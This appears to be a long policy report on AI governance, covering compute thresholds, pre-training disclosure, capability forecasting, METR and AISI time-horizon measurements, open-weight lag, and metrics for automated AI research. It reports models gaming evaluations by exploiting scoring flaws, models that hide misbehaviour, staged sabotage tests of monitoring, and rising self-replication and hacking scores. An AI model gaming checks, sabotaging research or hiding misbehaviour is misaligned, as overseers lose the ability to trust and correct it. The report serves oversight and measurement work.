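Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out only the largest models would have to rise as those models grow. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a threshold that started at 10^25 would reach 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. A threshold meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall as training becomes more efficient, to about 10^24 over the same two years even at the slowest rate Barnett cites.

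The European debate is mostly about raising the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and also letting developers rebut the presumption of risk, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). A higher threshold would reduce the Commission's workload, but it would also release smaller models from scrutiny just as they become more capable.

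### What a compute threshold misses

The best-known weakness of a threshold is that training can become more efficient. Barnett points out that a threshold works only as long as dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and smaller models remain harmless. Efficiency gains could make smaller models dangerous, and distributed training could let a developer avoid large clusters by splitting one run among many small sites. A government could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but it would then have to inspect many more owners.

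*Reinforcement learning after the main training.* OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and added to doubts about whether ever-larger pre-training was still worthwhile, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Developers were also improving models by rewarding them for solving problems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this added training can greatly improve performance with very little compute. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An extra 1% would take a model from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to about 9.1 × 10^24, so the model could become much more capable and still be below the EU line.

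Users can also get more ability from a model by using more computing when they run it, either letting it reason for longer or having it try a task many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold with its American and British counterparts and found that none of them imposed any duty based on this extra computing. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that does more computing when used. Such use is spreading fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each user has to pay for the extra computing, which limits how many can reach the highest level of ability, but this offers little protection if the user is a hostile state.

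In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and so benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A count of MiniMax's own training operations would leave out the compute Anthropic used to develop Claude.

It is hard to tell how much MiniMax saved. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies that learn from the leaders need fewer experiments, so a larger share of their research spending should go to final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that reasoning, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without one family of models whose cost is very uncertain.

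Several proposals aim to fix the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would add the computing used to run a model to the total. That is sensible in principle, but a developer cannot know before release how much computing its customers will buy, and the same model would have a different total for each customer. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that a study for the European Commission's research centre suggests also counting a model's users. This would help with harms that spread through wide use, but it would have missed Claude Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would keep the compute threshold but have regulators and experts review it regularly.

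Ansari would also keep the threshold as a first filter and add controls on how people run the finished model. The technology needed for 15 of 20 such controls is already in commercial use. None of the controls would be adequate against a capable state running the model on its own machines.

Most of these remedies take effect only once a model exists. To assess a model before then, a government needs to know more about the planned training run than its size, and only the developer can provide that information.

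### What a developer could report before and during training

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training as appropriate. They also promised to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things this could include:

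| Information | What a government could use it for |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Reserving testers' time and preparing public services |
| Expected compute | Seeing whether the model will cross a legal threshold |
| Description of the training data | Spotting sources of dangerous ability, such as biological sequences |
| Expected abilities and nearness to risk thresholds | Preparing defences, and comparing the prediction with later tests |
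| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Checking that the company will notice surprises |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the cluster | Confirming that no large run is secret, and assessing threats to the site |
| Security measures | Finding out where the company needs help against theft and sabotage |
| Evaluation teams, their resources and their time | Checking later that the promised tests took place |

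Officials can check the items against one another, which makes them more useful together. Suppose a developer reports a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP lasting 66 days. Those figures are consistent with a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips. If the cluster has 100,000 chips, it could do more than six times as much computation in that time, and officials would have reason to ask what the other chips are for.

Mulani and Whittlestone describe how a government could collect such information in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their pilot scheme is voluntary and covers only the most compute-intensive or most general models. Developers would send the government a "training run report" before training, update it during training, and complete it before and after deployment. The reports would cover compute, chips and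 location, and every evaluation of the model with its results. Ideally, the government would get at least a month's notice before training and another month before deployment.

One policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and national security officials. Mulani and Whittlestone think access to the finished model would not replace the reports, because it comes later and some facts about a model's development do not show up when the model is used. Three people could probably handle reports from a few companies, but they could not do much to verify them.

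For verification, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government before a large training run and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before giving access. This would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, so there would be no independent company to confirm their notices. A developer could also avoid the system by renting chips in a country outside it.

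EU law already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model has crossed the threshold or is expected to. According to the reasoning quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers can foresee the crossing because large training runs take so much planning.

Companies object that all this would expose commercial secrets. Competitors could use training dates to predict releases, and compute figures to get a rough idea of costs and performance. Details of the data might reveal sources that nobody else has, or give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to keep a government uninformed, especially about the size and location of clusters, which satellite analysts already publish. Companies also reveal a good deal when they need investors, as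 MiniMax and Z.ai did when they disclosed their research computing costs in order to sell shares in January 2026. Belfield argues that reporting wouldn't be much work either, since a company planning a frontier run already has the information.

A leak from the government would still do damage. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a few trusted officials see unredacted reports, and agree with the companies in advance on who else may learn what. Belfield suggests that a company publicly confirm that its security protections meet its commitments and give the details only to trusted bodies. With such precautions, the confidentiality objection justifies restricting who reads the reports, but not withholding them.

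A harder problem is that a company might avoid running a test if a bad result could be used against it. Mulani and Whittlestone therefore consider giving companies assurances about how officials may use the reports, possibly including protection from liability. With generous assurances, the government would get more honest information but be less able to act on it. Germany's new institute faces the same trade-off.

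### How far forecasts can be trusted

Developers predict the results of a training run with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier and usually smaller runs. A common form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit their losses, and uses them to calculate the loss of a much larger model. If α is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term.

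Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while a particular ability changes abruptly. In the earlier example of a four-stage network attack, modest gains at every stage tripled the chance of success. Training after the main run also changes abilities in ways this formula does not cover.

Some abilities are still predictable within one family of models. Epoch AI cites GPT-4's coding performance and the results of Meta's Llama 3 on a reasoning test as examples. Across families, which differ in data and methods, compute and benchmark scores are only correlated. A developer can therefore forecast its own next model better than a government can, which is a further reason to ask the developer for its prediction before training starts.

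Forecasts of spending have been accurate over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected investment of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). This was not a hard test, because the quarter had already begun and companies plan such spending well ahead.

Ability has been harder to predict: the models of spring 2026 outran both of AISI's trends for hacking skill. Forecasts of general human-level AI have moved much further, as the review in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows:

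| Forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (survey of 2022) | 2047 (survey of 2023) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (survey of 2022) | 2116 (survey of 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site: artificial general intelligence | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| A model comparing available compute with the human brain | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer data) |

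The dates depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the two ways of asking when machines will be able to do everything people do gave answers 69 years apart, and Metaculus uses a less demanding definition than many others. The direction of the revisions is more informative. If forecasters had been using all the available evidence, some estimates should have moved later and others earlier. All four moved earlier, which suggests that forecasters originally underestimated the pace of progress.

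Few of these forecasts can be checked yet, so there is little basis for saying which forecasters to trust. One exception comes from a 2025 survey in which experts estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect. The 81% forecast scores 0.04 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. A single question cannot show that the optimists are better forecasters in general. Still, the result came 14 years before the deadline, and a government that had planned around the 30% forecast would have been badly surprised.

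The review recommends treating such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an unlikely war, and deciding in advance which events should bring the dates forward. Its examples include an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own and AI taking over more than half of AI research.

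## Measuring how fast capabilities are growing

To find out how fast AI is improving, testers measure successive models in the same way and fit a curve to the results. Percentage scores work poorly for this because they stop at 100% and a rise from 40% to 60% has no obvious meaning outside the test. Time horizons, which express ability in hours of a human expert's time, are easier to compare and have no upper limit.

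### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by the research nonprofit METR. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the task and records their times. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. METR uses estimates when it has no reliable human times.

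Testers then connect the model to software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. They run it six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time. Some runs succeed only because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, so reviewers look for these runs and rescore them. Such cases are common, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

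A statistics program then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes an expert a time t. The program finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The other value, β, describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

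h80 = h / 2^(1.386 / β)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the latter according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes. These two values determine the curve. The longer horizon is 5.5 times the shorter, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 66% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about 29 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

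A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is the time a person needs, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

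### From horizons to a growth rate

If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms lie on a straight line when plotted against release dates. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Four models are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | log2 of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 0.62 |
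| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.58 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the figure for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The least-squares line through the four points rises by 0.30 doublings a month, or one doubling every 3.4 months. Without Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives one doubling every 4.3 months. Four points are too few to estimate progress, and these mix results from an older and a newer set of tasks, but they show how much one model can change the calculated doubling time.

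In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take an expert eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making recent progress look about a quarter faster (METR, 2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports the newest results, which cover public models with abilities relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

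That is close to the top of what one informed forecaster expected. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours.

### How far to trust the curve

A doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons it is calculated from. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.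 The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. Checking this requires data that METR has not published.

The curve also assumes that difficulty for a model rises evenly each time task length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' 50% horizons are now far above 30 minutes, so the problem mainly affects the older part of the curve. But GPT-5's 80% horizon was still between 2 and 30 minutes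 in August 2025, so growth in 80% horizons up to that point may look faster than it was.

### AISI's series for hacking

AISI applies the method to tasks where a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, for instance by working out how a program operates or attacking a website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability with the usual 2.5 million tokens per task.

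The institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. The second figure covers only the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over a year, the two rates multiply the horizon by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

At the slower of those rates, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes after one year and about 2 hours after two. At the faster rate, it would grow to about an hour and a half after one year and about 9 hours after two.

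The 8-month and 4.7-month estimates cover different periods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives 8 months as an upper bound on the doubling time between early 2023, when models could manage tasks of under ten minutes, and mid-2025, when they could manage tasks of more than an hour. The 4.7-month estimate comes from a trend line that starts in late 2024, which leaves out the slower early years. The lower figure therefore does not mean that progress sped up abruptly that winter.

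AISI tested whether the later estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 months (7.6-fold growth a year) and 5.0 months (5.3-fold). This check does not cover errors in the task lengths, which AISI measured for only just over a third of the tasks. Even the six tasks of eight hours or more have few human timings. If the difficulty of hacking tasks is as uneven as Fithian found for METR's tasks, part of the rise from a few minutes to half an hour may also have been easier than it looks.

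METR's results provide a partly independent check. From its data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, also at 80% reliability. The main estimates compare as follows:

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
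| METR, software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Faisal, on METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed above both of AISI's trends, but they failed too rarely for AISI to measure by how much. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and also completed the sixth when testers removed the token limit. By late November 2026 AISI had published no newer doubling time, so its estimate of 4.7 months describes the period before these models and may now be too long.

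The token limit may also make growth look slower than it is. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed limit understates their ability by more. AISI keeps the limit because, without it, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The institute's two cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In AISI's spring testing, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same checkpoint was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

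These results make it less likely that the jump was a quirk of the shorter tasks. But two ranges are too few to fit a curve and estimate a separate growth rate. The results also don't show what a model could do with unlimited resources, because performance was probably still improving when the models reached the 100-million-token limit.

### Trends in other abilities

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. Most of its results are success rates or comparisons with experts:

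| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Simplified tasks in copying itself to other computers | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts with PhDs in 2022 | 60% above them in 2025 |

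The biology experts scored 38%, so a result 60% better than theirs is a score of about 61%. The figures are hard to compare across rows, because a rise from 5% to 60% in copying tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 10% to 50% in hacking, depending on how hard the tasks are. But all the figures rose steeply, so the growth in hacking skill is unlikely to come only from the way AISI built that one test.

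The report also shows abilities advancing unevenly within a single field. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when the instructions did not name them. They still struggled to complete the design, for example joining the pieces in the wrong order.

Some progress comes from the software around a model. In late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs, by almost 40% over a basic setup. The difference has since narrowed. Testers who use the same basic setup for years keep their results comparable but miss improvements of this kind.

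The report covers models released up to October 2025, so the capability levels it reports are out of date. It is more useful as a record of which abilities were rising together before the jump in spring 2026.

### When a test runs out

A test is saturated when the best models do so well that it no longer separates them. Suppose one model succeeds on 98% of attempts and another on 99.5%. The weaker model fails four times as often, which could matter greatly in a long attack. But in 20 attempts, the weaker model has a 67% chance of a perfect score and the stronger one has a 90% chance, so testers would often see no difference between them.

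When a test suite saturates, the margin of error on a time horizon becomes wide. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In the four-model example above, replacing 12 hours with 5.3 would lengthen the doubling time from 3.4 months to 5.1, and replacing it with 66 would shorten it to 2.0. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

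Small decisions in the analysis also start to matter more. In a March 2026 post, METR (2026) described a mistake in the part of its method that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models' results. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

New tests can saturate quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examined what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5.

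The most direct remedy is to add longer tasks that the best models still fail. This is expensive, since timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may not finish. Testers therefore estimate more of the task lengths. The expanded suite can separate stronger models, but the task lengths it uses as a scale are less certain.

Testers can also make a task harder without making it longer. AISI plans to build new ranges and to add active defences to its existing ones, which have none so far. A model that completes the present ranges might do much worse against defenders. That difference would be informative because real targets are defended. Results from the defended ranges would form a new series, which testers could connect to the old one only by running the same models on both.

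*Composite indexes.* A third remedy is to combine many tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does this with a method similar to the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, B, and a slope, a, and finds the values that best reproduce all the scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − B)))

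Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 90%. On a harder benchmark, Y scores 50% and model Z scores 90%. If both slopes are 1, each increase from 50% to 90% corresponds to 2.2 points of ability, so Z is 4.4 points above X even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Z's predicted score on the easy benchmark would be 99%, which would make it hard to distinguish Z from other strong models there.

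A composite index can still measure progress after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as some models have been tested on both old and new ones. But a point has no meaning outside the index, so an official who learns that a model has gained 4.4 points still does not know what it can do. The scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes, and many of them test programming and mathematics.

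### From benchmark tasks to real work

That bias in what people test affects overall estimates of progress. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can easily reward a model for correct answers during training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out.

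METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week thus applies to tasks with a clear, checkable result, and does not mean that a model can replace a researcher for a week.

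The gap between tests and daily work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from the ECI with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, real work would be about five doublings behind the tests, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. However, Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

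METR's description of its tasks explains part of this. A two-hour task is one that a capable newcomer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the project may need far less time. Staff may also give a better model harder and vaguer work, which would lower its measured success. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a direct prediction about jobs or the speed of research.

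An attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, so developers can train models to hack in much the same way as they train them to program. A cyber agency therefore has more reason than a labour ministry to accept the fast growth trend.

### How far open-weight models lag

Growth in the capabilities of closed models also indicates when similar capabilities will become available without safeguards. Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by running an open-weight model on their tests, finding the closed model with the most similar results, and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI made this comparison using its cyber ranges and 70 of its shorter hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. It tested open-weight models from two Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

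| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Shorter tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Shorter tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months describes the better of the two models, GLM-5.2. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, that lag makes the closed models' horizon about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open models'. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the shorter tasks because it has so few of them, but the ranges are closer to a real attack, and the open models did worse on them. External data in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a lag of 4 to 8 months, though those data were not limited to hacking.

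The measured lag could mislead a government that uses it to plan its defences. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But AISI measures the lag from a closed model's release, and the developer may have been using the model for some time by then, so open models may be further behind the best models in existence than the measured lag shows.

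A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help with a step the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

The newest joint test shows why a lag measured in months can be misleading after a sudden advance. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent frontier models. One of the tests used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on this test, while Kimi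 K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels.

GLM-5.2 had matched a February model on AISI's shorter tasks. If Kimi K3 falls between that February model and the April models, it was three to five months behind, which is no more than the usual lag. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made an unusually large advance in April, so a lag of the same length now meant a much wider gap in capability. The time defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview depends on how quickly open-weight developers can repeat that advance. AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict how long that would take.

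## Tracking what happens inside AI companies

The trends described so far use release dates, so they miss models that companies are using only internally. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that companies used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally first, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, that model could have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as that of the company's best public model.

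Monitoring based on releases also misses how a company's own staff use its models. Companies want AI to do AI research, which could bring the next model sooner. It could also speed up work on safety, but perhaps by less, because progress in safety is harder to measure. For instance, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make safety seem to be improving. A shortage of chips might limit any acceleration. Benchmarks cannot show how large the effect is, because most cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes fourteen metrics, most of which would use data from inside the companies.

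### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Their main concern is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

AI needs more oversight when it makes more errors, produces more work or influences more important decisions. How much oversight a company achieves depends partly on its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, though a company can leave some of these unused to save time or money.

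Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training software in a week, and a person ought to review each one. Staff have time for 800 reviews but do only 600, leaving 400 changes unreviewed. They could review 200 of these in the time they already have, but the company would need more reviewers for the other 200.

Automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. But agents can produce work faster than people can check it, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

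### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues sort the metrics into four groups according to how a company would collect them.

| Group | Metric | What the company would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas |
| Experiments | Comparisons with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
| Experiments | Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring catches |
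| Experiments | Misalignment tests | Models' tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views | AI use and speed-ups that researchers report |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run |
| Operational records | Researcher time | Share of working time spent on each activity |
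| Operational records | Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review |
| Operational records | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research |
| Organisational records | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Organisational records | Compute distribution | Compute used for each activity |
| Organisational records | Capital share | Compute's share of research spending |
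| Organisational records | Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval |

A company measures compute distribution by recording how much of its computing goes to pre-training, later training, experiments, tests, internal use of its models and serving customers. As AI takes over research, the share that goes to internal use should rise. Comparing internal use with customer use helps distinguish automation from growth. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal use triples while customer use doubles, AI is probably doing more of the company's own work. Companies already track their computing closely to control costs, so the main task would be agreeing on categories. The metric can understate automation when a new model does the same work with less compute.

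Capital share has an exact definition:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes staff, compute and all other costs. The table applies the formula to an invented company that spends $10 billion in its first year, and to two versions of its second year.

| Spending in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2, bigger training runs | Year 2, more research by AI |
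|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and experiments | 5.5 | 11 | 7 |
| Compute for internal use of models | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Staff | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital share | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Internal use as a share of R&D compute | 8% | 8% | 42% |

The capital share rises from 60% to 75% in both versions, but only in the second has the company handed much more of its research to AI. An official would need the compute distribution to tell the two apart. The capital share can also rise simply because compute becomes more expensive. A 20% price increase, with nothing else changed, would raise the first year's share from 60% to 64%.

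To track how researchers spend their time, software would sort the activity on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI tools and reviewing their output. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each category. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The figures could also show weaker oversight. If researchers increased their weekly review time from 4 hours to 8 while AI produced five times as much work, each piece would get 60% less review time. The software cannot measure how carefully people read, and staff may object to the tracking.

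The survey of high-stakes decisions would cover those such as starting a large training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. For each one, the people responsible would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe how they checked its work. A company could add the questions to its existing approval forms. The answers would be subjective, and staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

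Two metrics concern AI that works against its developer. In an oversight test, the company instructs a model to sabotage an experiment or plant a hidden weakness in code, and measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. The test does not show how often a model would try this unprompted. The second metric counts subversion incidents during real research, and records how the company detected each one and whether it looked deliberate. The count leaves out any attempts that the monitoring misses.

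Oversight retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap. A company would randomly sample AI-generated code and analyses, and record who reviewed them, what defects they or others later found, and when. If defects rise while review stays the same, AI-generated work needs more oversight than before. Chan and colleagues rate this one of the hardest metrics to collect, because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and humans and AI often produce work together.

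Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, and small changes in them can matter a great deal. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most 10 times as fast as before. At 95%, the limit is 20 times. A five-point rise in the metric would therefore double the possible speed, unless chips or other constraints held research back first.

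### What governments could collect in confidence

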